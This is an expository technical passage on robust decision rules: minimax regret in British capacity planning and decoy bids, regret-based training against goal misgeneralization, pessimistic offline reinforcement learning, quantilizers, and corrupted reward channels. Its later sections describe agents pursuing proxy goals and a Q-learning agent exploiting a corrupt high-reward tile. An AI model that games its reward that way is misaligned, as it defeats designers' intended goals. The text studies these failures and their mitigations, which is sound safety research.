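Anderson and Zachary also compare the two rules on random problems. Each problem has two equally likely scenarios and three options, and all six costs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Minimizing the worst cost gives an average cost of 12/35, or 0.3429. Minimizing the worst regret gives an average of 0.3286, which they obtained by simulation. A planner who knows that the scenarios are equally likely and minimizes expected cost averages 0.3250. Not using the probabilities therefore raises the average cost by 0.018 under minimax cost and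 0.004 under minimax regret. This is a favourable setting, though, because the scenarios are equally likely and the planner knows every cost exactly.

Minimax regret can pick an option that no set of scenario probabilities would make the cheapest in expectation, so it is not equivalent to giving all scenarios equal weight. In another of their examples, option x is such an option. It costs 4, 3 and 3 in three scenarios, while option y costs 0, 5 and 2, and option z costs 5, 0 and 0. The best option in each scenario costs 0, so the regrets equal the costs, and the rule picks x.

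### A few scenarios decide the answer

Suppose a planner has to choose a single number, such as how much generating capacity to secure. At the minimax regret choice, there is usually one scenario in which securing more would increase the regret and another in which securing less would. These two scenarios determine the choice. The others can change without affecting it, as long as none of them comes to have a higher regret at that choice than these two.

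Anderson and Zachary prove this for any number of quantities. If the planner chooses n quantities from a convex set, at most n + 1 of the arbitrarily chosen scenarios determine the solution, and deleting all the others would not change it. The result holds for both minimax cost and minimax regret. It requires that the solution be unique for every subset of scenarios and that the costs or regrets be quasiconvex, which means that the decisions with a cost (or regret) below any given level form a convex set.

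Their case study is the British electricity system. Each year the system operator, National Grid, recommends how much capacity the country should secure for a future winter, using minimax regret, which it calls "least worst regret". In its 2015 report, on the winter of 2019–20, it considered 19 scenarios: five core scenarios and 14 variations, such as a severe winter or low renewable output. It valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and each megawatt of new capacity at £49,000, and recommended 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that this figure depended only on two of the variations, the most extreme at either end, and not on any of the five core scenarios.

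In the report's data, expected unmet demand falls roughly exponentially as capacity rises, and the scenarios differ mainly in where the curve lies. With curves of this shape, an error that moves the highest scenario up by one gigawatt raises the recommendation by between half a gigawatt and one gigawatt, at a cost of up to £49 million, but moving a middle scenario by the same amount does not change it. A planner who used probabilities would also pay most attention to high demand, because shortages are so expensive, but could give an extreme scenario less weight for being unlikely. Under minimax regret, a scenario with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as much as one with a one-in-three chance.

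After Anderson and Zachary presented their analysis, National Grid examined the sensitivity of its method in its 2017 report, and that year's recommendation held up. In 2021 the government's panel of technical experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

The limit of n + 1 does not apply when the choice is a set of yes-or-no decisions, and the answer can then be even less stable. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three possible projects and five scenarios, in which minimax regret rejects all three projects. Deleting any one scenario changes the decision, and each deletion leads to a different selection, including one in which all three projects are built.

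### An option that nobody picks

Regret depends on the best available option in each scenario, so adding an option can change the regrets of all the others. The minimax regret choice can then switch from one of the original options to another. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that most theories of rational choice include.

Suppose a planner compares two bids, A and B, in low-demand and high-demand scenarios. B's owner then submits a second bid, Z.

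| Bid | Cost, low demand | Cost, high demand | Largest regret without Z | Largest regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 3 | 14 | – | 6 |

Without Z, the planner picks A. With Z on the list, A costs 5 more than the best bid under low demand, so the planner picks B. If the two scenarios are equally likely, B has the highest average cost of the three.

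Anderson and Zachary prove that this trick works for any option that is strictly the cheapest in at least one scenario, and they show how to construct the decoy. Suppose M is the highest cost of any option in any scenario, and L is the largest of the lowest costs in each scenario. The decoy should cost M in every scenario except one where the favoured option is strictly the cheapest, and in that scenario it should cost M − L less than the favoured option. The favoured option's largest regret is then M − L, and every rival's is higher. (To avoid a tie with the decoy, the bidder can raise the decoy's high costs slightly above M, as in the table.) The bidder needs a fair idea of the competing costs and must be confident that the planner will not accept the decoy. It doesn't need to misstate any probability or falsify anyone else's figures, so an audit of the scenarios would not reveal the trick.

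The same thing can happen without a manipulator. Anderson and Zachary's fourth example has three projects, and the total cost is the sum of their individual costs. Negative costs are profits.

| Scenario | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −2 |

With all three projects on offer, minimax regret selects only Y, with a largest regret of 2. If Z is not on offer, it selects both X and Y, with a largest regret of 1. Offering Z therefore removes X from the selection, although the planner builds Z in neither case. This happens because in scenario C, when Z is available, the best selection is Y and Z, with a profit of 4. Building X and Y makes a profit of only 1, so its regret is 3. Without Z, the best possible profit in that scenario is 2, so the regret of building X and Y is only 1. Minimax cost would not have this problem,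 since leaving out a project that it doesn't select never changes its selection. The problem matters in practice because National Grid also uses least worst regret to help decide which reinforcements of the transmission network to start each year.

Grouping decisions differently can change them too. In another example, two identical projects each cost 3 in one scenario and save 4 in the other. A planner approves both when considering them separately but only one when considering them together, because the first project partly offsets the loss from not having the second. Minimax cost gives the same answers as minimax regret here.

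### Remedies and their limits

Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, a rule that minimizes a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets satisfies the independence condition only if it amounts to minimizing expected cost for some set of probabilities. Changing the cost of a third option can raise the regrets of the other two by the same amount in one scenario. For the ranking of those two to stay the same after every such change, the rule has to minimize a weighted sum of the regrets, and the weights act as probabilities.

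They suggest median regret as a partial remedy. It compares each option with the median cost in a scenario instead of the lowest. An extremely cheap decoy affects the median much less than the minimum, and the recipe above no longer works for every option. The protection is weak when there are few bids. In the example with bids A, B and Z, the planner who uses median regret also picks A before Z arrives and B afterwards, because a third bid can move the median of two a long way. When there are many bids, one decoy can shift the median only part of the way to a neighbouring bid, though a bidder could submit several decoys.

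Another proposal addresses the dependence on scenarios. The planner chooses a few core scenarios, adds extreme versions of each, and requires that no extreme version be more probable than its core scenario. The planner then minimizes the highest expected regret over all the probabilities that meet this requirement. If the regret is 2 in a core scenario and 10 in its extreme version, the extreme version can have at most half the pair's weight, so the pair's highest expected regret is 6 instead of 10. When the conditions apply only within each group of scenarios, at most n + 1 groups determine the answer, but several scenarios in each group can now contribute to it. Anderson and Zachary consider this an attractive compromise. The planner has to make some judgement about probabilities, but it is much easier to defend the claim that one scenario is no more likely than another than to defend a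 numerical probability. Decoys can still affect the choice, because the rule still depends on regrets.

The best defence of the original rule is that some dependence on the list of options is reasonable. Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 and published the axioms for expected utility, which the rule violates, in 1954. Anderson and Zachary describe eight axioms, published by the economist Jörg Stoye in 2011, that together imply minimax regret. Stoye's axioms replace the independence condition with weaker versions. The more important of these allows a new option to change the choice only if the planner picks it or if it is better than every existing option in at least one scenario, so an option that is never the best in any scenario can't act as a decoy.

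This is a fair answer if someone could deliver bid Z at a cost of 3 under low demand, because the planner who picks A would then give up 5 in that scenario. It doesn't work if Z exists only to change the comparison. A planner who uses minimax regret therefore has a reason to check whether bidders could deliver even the bids that are about to lose.

### Regret that has to be estimated

The planner in these examples knows what each option costs in each scenario, but in reinforcement learning a program often has to estimate regret from experience. One training method uses a second program, the adversary, to choose the environments in which an agent practises, such as mazes with different layouts. The adversary looks for environments where the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is large. The best possible score is usually unknown, so the adversary relies on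 substitutes.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two common substitutes for regret. One takes the highest score the agent has reached in an environment and subtracts the agent's own prediction of its score. The other averages how far results exceed the agent's predictions. In a simulated robot navigation task, neither was good at identifying the environments where the agent had most to learn. They measured this by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. The usual methods are meant to find the agent's weaknesses, but the environments they chose averaged only 0.01 to 0.02 on this measure, and the agent already solved them 84% to 97% of the time.

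When Rutherford and colleagues chose environments directly by p(1 − p), the average rose to 0.22 and the trained agents did better in the worst cases among 10,000 solvable environments. They did about as well with a score close to true regret, the agent's failure rate on solvable environments only. This suggests that the problem was the regret estimates rather than training on regret. Failure rate worked poorly as a score when the program could also pick impossible environments, where the agent always fails but has no regret because no agent could succeed.

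Regret-based training has since been proposed as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in at most a fraction ε of the training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average score within ε of the best possible. Ordinary training that stops within ε of the optimum can therefore produce such a mouse.

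Minimax regret rules this out. An agent that can see which maze it is in could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and so loses at most ε on average under any later mix of the same mazes. If the adversary finds environments whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens only to ε + η. If every regret estimate is accurate to within e, the environment with the highest estimate has a regret within 2e of the true maximum, and the loss is at most ε + 2e. Small errors in estimated regret therefore do limited harm, but the guarantee is of little use if the estimates can miss most of the regret in the environments that matter.

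Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of training environments that separate the true goal from the substitute. The cheese is usually in the corner in the first world and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training mostly offers 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test offers 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse with the wrong goal keeps collecting keys it doesn't need. To succeed, ordinary training on random environments needed a share of about 10% in the first and third worlds and about 1% in the second. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the first world. The strongest of them also makes edited copies of high-regret environments. When it received the exact best score, calculated by a separate algorithm, it succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

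The same method did worse than ordinary training in the world of keys and chests when it used estimated regret. It estimated the best possible score as the highest score the agent had reached so far. In environments with few chests, the agent rarely reached a high score by chance, so the estimated regret was low even though the true regret was high, and the adversary skipped those environments. The bias hurt this method more than a simpler one that could only replay environments it had already sampled, because this method could also search for new environments with high estimated regret, and the errors in the estimate misdirected that search.

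Maximin did even worse. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the environments with the lowest achievable score, the adversary could pick mazes that no agent can solve, and the resulting agents performed poorly everywhere. As in the disaster scenario, the worst case was the same whatever the agent did. Minimax regret avoids this problem, but it still depends on its list of scenarios. When the training environments included none of the revealing kind, the regret-based methods also failed, unless the adversary could create such environments by moving the cheese or changing the numbers of keys and chests.

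## Proofs about pessimistic learning from fixed data

Learners that can run new trials usually add a bonus to the estimated value of actions they have rarely tried. If the bonus makes a bad action look good, the learner tries it, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate. An offline learner has only a fixed record, so the estimate would stay too high, and nothing would correct it before someone relied on it. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) therefore reverse the sign of the bonus, which turns it into a penalty.

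The penalty guards against estimates that are too high by luck, like the one for the rarely tried rival in the earlier example. Jin and colleagues call the problem a spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the choice of action and the error in its estimate. If 100 actions all have a true value of 0, and the data contain one trial of each with random noise of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages about 2.5.

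### The guarantee for a single choice

Let r̂(a) be the estimated reward of action a, r(a) its true average reward and b(a) the penalty. Suppose that every interval holds, meaning that r̂(a) is within b(a) of r(a) for every action. Let a* be the best action and â the action with the highest r̂ − b, which the learner picks. Then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*).

The first and last steps use the intervals for â and a*, and the middle step holds because the learner preferred â. The loss is therefore at most 2b(a*), twice the best action's penalty, however uncertain the other actions are. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) points out that the argument works with any other action in place of a*. If the record hardly covers the best action but covers a decent one well, the learner is guaranteed to do almost as well as the decent one.

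Now let the intervals fail. Define the excess x(a) = r̂(a) − r(a) − b(a), the amount by which the overestimate of an action exceeds its penalty. It is negative when the penalty is more than large enough. Since r̂(a) − b(a) equals r(a) + x(a), the learner is really maximizing the true reward plus the excess, and its loss satisfies

r(a*) − r(â) ≤ x(â) − x(a*).

If the best action's interval holds, −x(a*) is at most 2b(a*), as before. But any positive excess of the chosen action now adds to the bound on the loss, and the learner tends to choose actions with a large excess.

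Under the plug-in rule all penalties are zero, so the excess is the estimation error. Selection tends to favour overestimated options. This is sometimes called the optimizer's curse, a term that Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) take from decision analysis in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. With a penalty, the learner no longer favours every overestimated action, but it still favours those whose penalties are too small for their errors.

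Random errors in the penalties can make the cautious learner worse than the plug-in rule. Suppose there are 100 actions whose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The estimates are equally reliable, so correct penalties would be equal, and the learner would choose the same action as the plug-in rule, falling short of the best action by about 0.73 on average. If the penalties instead vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, they have the same effect as extra noise in the estimates, and the average shortfall rises to about 1.06.

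### An example with three actions

Suppose a learner must choose between three actions. Action A's estimated and true values are both 0.70, and its penalty is 0.05. Action B's estimated and true values are both 0.50, and it has no penalty. Action C's estimated value is 0.80, but its true value is only 0.40, and its penalty is 0.45.

| Penalties | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice | Loss |
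|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plug-in rule) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | C | 0.30 |
| As stated | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | A | 0 |
| All halved | 0.675 | 0.50 | 0.575 | A | 0 |
| All doubled | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | A | 0 |
| Only C's reduced to 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.70 | C | 0.30 |
| Only A's raised to 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.35 | B | 0.20 |

The overall scale of the penalties matters little here. The learner picks A whenever it multiplies all the penalties by the same number between 0.25 and 4, and adding the same amount to every penalty never changes a choice. Smaller errors can change the choice when they differ between penalties, especially when they go in opposite directions. If A's penalty doubles to 0.10, C's penalty only has to fall below 0.20 for the learner to pick C.

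When C's penalty is too small, the learner makes the same mistake as the plug-in rule. When A's penalty is too large, every interval still holds and the guarantee is still valid, but the guarantee now allows a loss of up to 0.50. Caution alone can also cause a loss. If C's estimate had been correct, at 0.40, the plug-in rule would have picked A, while the learner with the inflated penalty for A would still have picked B and lost 0.20.

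The example also shows that the guarantee's condition is stricter than the learner needs. C's estimate is too high by 0.40, so its interval misses the true value once its penalty drops below 0.40, but the learner keeps picking A until the penalty drops below 0.15. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) describes the usual requirement that the truth lie inside the confidence set as a flaw in the theory. In problems with a separate estimate for each situation and action, meeting this requirement adds a factor to the bound that grows with the number of actions. Analysing a smaller set directly avoids that factor and gives a better bound. The paper leaves the extension to more general models for future work.

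Minimax regret would do worse with the same intervals. A's value could be from 0.65 to 0.75 and C's from 0.35 to 1.25, so the largest regret is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for C, and the rule picks C. If rewards cannot exceed 1, the largest regret for A falls to 0.35 and the rule picks A. Jiang and Xie treat the choice between the two objectives as a matter of preference. They also mention a third, which maximizes the worst-case improvement over a reference policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). If the true model is among those considered, the resulting policy is never worse than the reference.

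### Decisions over many steps

Jin and colleagues extend the rule to problems with H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. There, the learner estimates each action's average reward in each state, subtracts a penalty Γ and picks the action with the highest result. At each earlier step, it estimates the reward plus the pessimistic value of the next state, subtracts another penalty and picks again. It also keeps every value between 0 and the number of steps left, which is the most the agent could still earn.

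The penalties are valid if, with high probability, Γ is at least as large as the error from using the record instead of the true averages, for every state, action and step. The loss is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would take. If the penalty is 0.05 at each of 20 steps on that path, the learner loses at most 2 out of a possible total of 20.

To prove this, Jin and colleagues define ι as an action's true reward plus the true average of the next state's calculated value, minus the action's own calculated value. If a learner always picks the action with the highest calculated value, its loss is at most the sum of ι along the best policy's path minus the sum along the learned policy's path. When the penalties Γ are valid, ι is between 0 and 2Γ. Subtracting the learned policy's sum therefore cannot increase the loss, so the loss is at most twice the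 sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.

In the same decomposition, ι can be negative where the penalty is too small, and each negative value along the learned policy's path adds to the bound. For example, a value of −0.05 at each of 20 steps adds 1. The learned policy tends to go where ι is most negative.

Random errors in the penalties can therefore add up over a long path. Suppose that each of ten steps offers two equally good actions, and that their penalties have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero along a path fixed in advance, but the learner picks the action with the smaller penalty at each step, which makes the calculated total too high by about 0.56 on average. This does no harm when the learner is choosing only between equally good actions, but the learner would tend to reject an alternative with accurate penalties that is truly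 worth 0.5 more.

Correct penalties also have to grow with the number of steps, H, because early actions affect everything that follows. Jin and colleagues calculate penalties for models in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features. The penalty at each step is proportional to H, so the sum over all steps, which bounds the loss, is proportional to H². This bound shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded episodes. If the number of steps doubles, the bound quadruples, and the learner needs about 16 times as many episodes to return it to its previous level.

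Part of the penalty is needed because the learner uses the same episodes at every step, which makes the errors at different steps depend on one another. If the learner uses a separate set of episodes for each step, the multiplier in the penalty can be proportional to √d instead of d, but each estimate is then based on fewer episodes.

### Which policies the record has to cover

The bound contains only the penalties on the best policy's path, so the data can be sparse everywhere else. Researchers measure coverage of that path with a coefficient C*. For each pair of state and action, they divide how often the best policy produces the pair by how often it appears in the data, and C* is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy produces a pair in 10% of episodes and the data contain it in 1%, C* is at least 10. If the data never contain it, C* is infinite.

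Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, rank the usual assumptions about data by strength. The strongest requires every reachable combination of state and action to appear in the record with positive probability. A somewhat weaker one limits the coverage ratio for all policies. The weakest requires only that the record cover one optimal policy, which they consider arguably the least a learner needs to find the optimal value.

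The difference can be very large. Jiang and Xie consider a tree of decisions in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps there are 1,048,576 paths, and the largest ratio across all of them is at least that number, whatever the record contains. But if a tenth of the recorded episodes follow the best path, C* is 10.

Jin and colleagues also prove that, for any learner, there are problems in which its expected loss is at least a constant times the uncertainty along the best path. Pessimism is therefore as good as possible in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a sharper result for problems with S states and a separate estimate for each state and action. With n episodes of H steps, the loss of its method is of order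 √(H³SC*/n), which matches the lower limit up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of steps then requires about 8 times as much data to keep the same bound. The bound for the earlier method of Rashidinejad and colleagues has H⁵ in place of H³, so doubling the steps would require about 32 times as much.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also show that a pessimistic learner can benefit from good data without knowing how good the data are. When the data come almost entirely from an expert, the loss can shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples, compared with 1/√N for ordinary data. A hundred times as much data then reduces the loss a hundredfold instead of tenfold. They prove that choosing by the lower confidence bound achieves the best possible rate in both cases when the learner makes one decision per situation, but they describe their results for other settings as mixed.

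Coverage is hard to check because C* depends on a policy that is not yet known and on how the environment responds to it. A user can know that the learner will compete with every well-covered policy without knowing whether any of those policies is good. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends estimating coverage before deployment and collecting more data if it is poor. When C* is infinite, no method can reliably improve on existing behaviour without further assumptions.

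The weaker requirement on the data also comes with a strong requirement on the penalties, which have to be large enough even for the other actions, of which the data may include almost no examples. A learner that counts observations can meet this requirement by giving the maximum penalty to anything not in the data, but a learner that generalizes from one state to another has to work out how reliable its generalizations are.

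### When the model is wrong

Most real problems have too many states to estimate each one separately, so the learner fits a model with a limited number of parameters. The guarantee then depends on conditions that more data cannot make true. One is realizability, meaning that some setting of the parameters gives the true values. Another is Bellman completeness, meaning that a backward step from any value function the model can represent gives a function it can also represent.

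Pessimistic value iteration needs an even stronger condition. Subtracting a penalty can produce a function that the model cannot represent, so the usual proofs assume that the model can represent the result of a backward step from any function. Jiang and Xie show that, for linear models, this assumption holds only if the environment itself is linear in the chosen features.

If the conditions fail, the learner faces the earlier problem, in which the penalty shrinks as data arrives but the bias remains. Suppose C's estimate of 0.80 comes from a wrong model and stays at 0.80 however much data arrives. With A's penalty at 0.05, three actions and a 95% confidence level, C's penalty under the earlier formula falls below 0.15 after about 107 trials. From then on the learner picks C and loses 0.30.

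In ordinary prediction, enlarging a model never moves its best fit further from the truth. But enlarging a model can make it violate completeness more severely, because it then has more value functions whose backward steps it must represent. Jiang and Xie also show that realizability does not guarantee success. In their example, the model has one parameter and contains the exact answer, yet a standard method can diverge even with unlimited data. They also cite a proof by Foster and colleagues that realizability and good coverage of a policy are not enough, in general, to estimate the policy's value accurately from a manageable amount of data.

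Another method makes weaker assumptions about the model. It keeps every value function that fits the data about as well as the true one should, and scores each policy by the lowest value that any of them assigns to it. Completeness has to hold only for the policy used as the comparison. For every other policy, the true value function only has to be in the class, because the lowest value in the set then cannot exceed the true value. The method can also work with weaker coverage, since errors in opposite directions can cancel along a path, whereas pessimistic value iteration adds a penalty at every step. A version of this method keeps a set of plausible models of the environment instead of value functions, which makes it maximin expected utility with a set built from data.

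These proofs mostly don't cover neural networks. Jiang and Xie note that the guarantee fails under a common shortcut, which applies the linear penalty formula to the features in a network's last layer. Practical versions of the set-based method also make simplifications that invalidate its guarantee. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes offline learning with wrong models as poorly understood, but suggests testing linear models by fitting the values on data from random behaviour and checking whether the errors on held-out data grow with the number of steps. If they do, the features are inadequate.

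Even with a correct model, the proof by Jin and colleagues requires the recorded rewards and next states to be what the environment really produced. The recorded actions can be chosen in any way, even by an adversary.

### When pessimism helps

Buckman and colleagues start from a bound that applies to any decision based on estimates. For any comparison option, the loss is at most that option's shortfall from the best option, plus the amount by which its value is underestimated, plus the largest overestimate among all the options. Underestimates therefore do little harm as long as one good option has a fair estimate, but a single large overestimate can cause a large loss. The bound cannot be improved in general. If two options have true values of 0 and 1 and both are estimated at 1, a learner that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 1, which equals the bound.

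They then vary the strength of the penalty with a number α, from 0 for the plug-in rule to 1 for full pessimism. If a comparison policy has uncertainty m and the most uncertain policy has uncertainty M, the loss is at most

the comparison policy's shortfall + (1 + α)m + (1 − α)M.

If an optimal comparison policy has m = 0.05, and M = 0.45, the bound is 0.50 for the plug-in rule (α = 0) and 0.10 for full pessimism (α = 1). A small bound requires data about every policy under the plug-in rule, but about only one good policy under full pessimism.

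In Buckman and colleagues' bound, M is at least as large as m, so raising α never increases the bound and α = 1 always minimizes it. Their claim that the best α generally lies between the extremes does not follow from the bound, and has to rest on average results or on doubts about the uncertainties. If the stated uncertainties are twice as large as necessary, α = 0.5 already removes the last term. If they are only half as large as they should be, a learner at α = 1 has the protection that correct uncertainties would give it at α = 0.5, and the bound in the example is 0.30.

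Buckman and colleagues argue that the worst case is typical, although the bound itself does not show how often it occurs. Their reason is that most real tasks have very many bad policies and few good ones, and the data contain little information about most policies. The plug-in rule is then likely to overestimate several policies with little data and pick one of them, which will probably be bad. This argument is plausible but is not a theorem, and it depends on the data. Varied data leave fewer policies uncertain, so the plug-in rule does better, and in one of their video-game tests it came close to the optimum while the pessimistic learner barely improved on copying the recorded behavior.

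Pessimism has a clearer advantage over imitation when the data mix a few expert episodes with many random ones. An imitator copies the mixture, so enough random episodes ruin its performance. A pessimistic learner can use the rewards to tell good actions from bad and still perform much like the expert.

Pessimistic learners may also do better by choosing at random. Suppose the data contain two trials of each of two actions. In one of Buckman and colleagues' formulas, the uncertainty of a policy that picks the first action with probability ξ is proportional to √(ξ²/2 + (1 − ξ)²/2). This expression equals 0.71 for either action alone and 0.50 for an even mixture, because the mixture uses all four trials. If the two actions have equal estimates, the pessimistic learner prefers the mixture, much as a coin flip protects someone who bets on Ellsberg's urn B.

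For neural networks, Buckman and colleagues knew of no way to calculate uncertainties that met the conditions of their proofs. Many practical methods instead penalize a policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. Buckman and colleagues show that this is equivalent to assigning the maximum possible uncertainty everywhere, which is always valid but usually far too high. A learner penalized this way may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data. If it values each reward 1% less for every step of delay, a hundredth of the full penalty is enough to make it copy the recorded behaviour. It avoids uneven errors in the uncertainties, but it can improve on the recorded behaviour only by giving up nearly all of the bound's protection.

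## Quantilizers and agents held close to a learned base distribution

Agents that stay close to trusted behaviour, such as quantilizers and agents with a limit on KL divergence, need a base distribution D but not a separate uncertainty estimate for every action. Quantilizers tolerate large errors in estimated utility, but an error in D can remove much of the protection.

### The quantilizer guarantee

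The guarantee follows from the quantilizer's 1/q limit on how much more likely any action can become than under D. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the estimated utility leaves out. If c(a) is never negative, one can multiply both sides of Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, a factor of 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. This factor corresponds to the 1/α in conditional value-at-risk, except that here the agent reweights its own actions.

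The designer doesn't have to know anything about c, because the inequality holds for each action separately. It doesn't matter which actions are costly, as long as D has a low expected cost.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind. Carey's version of the proof starts with any strategy and considers the action whose probability has risen most relative to D. All the hidden cost might fall on that action. If D picks it once in 1,000 times and the agent always picks it, the cost is 1,000 times as high as under D. A quantilizer with the same largest increase has at least as much estimated utility. The argument also counts against agents that maximize a weighted sum of utility and similarity to D, since they can settle on a single action that D hardly ever picks.

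Choosing q requires some knowledge of the costs. Suppose that estimated utilities under D are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that D's expected hidden cost is 0.1. The guaranteed net result is the average utility in the top fraction q minus 0.1/q, which is 0.90 at q = 0.2 but −7.3 at q = 0.01. If the expected hidden cost is really 0.2, the guarantee falls by 0.5 at q = 0.2 and by 10 at q = 0.01.

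### Hidden benefits and repeated choices

The proof fails if hidden costs can be negative, that is, if some actions have benefits that the estimated utility leaves out. Suppose half of D's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other half a hidden cost of 1. The expected hidden cost under D is zero, so the bound of 1/q times that cost is also zero. But if the utility estimates rank the costly half higher, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only costly actions and has an expected hidden cost of 1.

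Carey extends the guarantee to cases where no hidden benefit exceeds some limit b. If D's average hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's is at most k/q + b(1 − q)/q, which equals 1 in the example. If hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of D has any guarantee. If only costs are limited, the better of imitation and plain maximization has a stronger guarantee than any quantilizer in between.

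Repetition is a separate problem. MIRI's announcement mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes at each of n steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under D. Suppose a disaster needs five wrong actions in a row, each with a probability of 0.01 under D. The base distribution produces the whole sequence once in 10 billion attempts. If the estimates rank those actions highly, a 0.1-quantilizer produces it once in 100,000. (If the total cost is just a sum of separate costs, and earlier actions don't affect later situations, the factor stays at 1/q.)

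The agent can avoid the compounding by quantilizing once, over complete plans, but it then gives up much of the benefit. If the utilities of the five steps are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, sampling from the top tenth at every step raises expected total utility by 8.8, compared with 3.9 for sampling from the top tenth of complete plans.

### Errors in the base distribution

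The guarantee is relative to the distribution the agent samples from. Suppose q = 0.01, and the people whose behaviour the designer trusts would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.000001. A quantilizer based on their true distribution causes one with probability at most 0.0001. If a learned model of these people instead gives catastrophe a probability of 0.0001, the bound rises to 0.01, and the quantilizer reaches it if all the catastrophic actions rank in the top 1%.

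An agent that imitated the learned model would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.0001, so quantilizing multiplies the error by a hundred. An unrestricted maximizer would do worse than either if a catastrophic action had the highest estimated utility, because it would pick that action every time.

Errors in estimated utility are much less dangerous to a quantilizer. The proof doesn't use the ranking, so with the correct base the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.0001 even if an adversary sets every utility. Bad estimates make the agent less useful and can raise the probability of catastrophe to that bound, but they can't change the bound.

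Ordinary training does little to prevent a learned base distribution from overstating the probability of catastrophe. Training usually minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each recorded action, and overstating the probability of catastrophe by 0.0001 raises this loss by only about 0.0001. A record without catastrophes also gives limited assurance, since it must contain about 30,000 actions to reject a true probability of 0.0001 with 95% confidence, and about 3 million to reject 0.000001. A designer who could recognize catastrophic actions could count them in samples from the learned model, but could also screen them out directly.

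Even a uniform base distribution requires a choice of what it is uniform over. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give an example with two states, one honest and one corrupt. In the corrupt state, the observed reward is high but the true reward is zero. One action leads to the honest state and all the others to the corrupt one. With 100 actions, choosing uniformly among actions leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, while choosing uniformly between the two states leads there half the time.

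### Corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ on a scale from 0 to 1, and stays there. They show that no agent can do well without some limit on corruption, because the true rewards could be exactly the reverse of the observed ones. They therefore assume that at most a fraction f of the states is corrupt, and that high rewards are common, with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states having a reward of δ or more.

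Then at most a fraction f/(1 − δ) of the agent's candidates is corrupt, and its average true reward is at least δ(1 − f/(1 − δ)). The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with the best possible. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reward maximizer or an agent that uses Bayesian reasoning to correct for corruption can lose nearly everything. But the guarantee depends on f. If the designer sets the threshold for 0.1% and 1% of the states are corrupt, the possible loss rises to about 0.34, compared with 0.19 at the right threshold.

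They tested the idea in a small grid world with one corrupt tile and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard reward-maximizing method, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and had an average true reward between 0.01 and 0.03. At its best threshold, the quantilizing agent averaged 0.38 with one goal, 0.62 with two and 0.77 with four. Results varied widely between runs because the agent commits to one tile, which may be the corrupt one. With one goal, the agent averaged only 0.05 at the theory's recommended threshold of 0.8, although an even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile would have averaged 0.45. Most tiles are worth only 0.1, so the assumption that high rewards are common does not hold.

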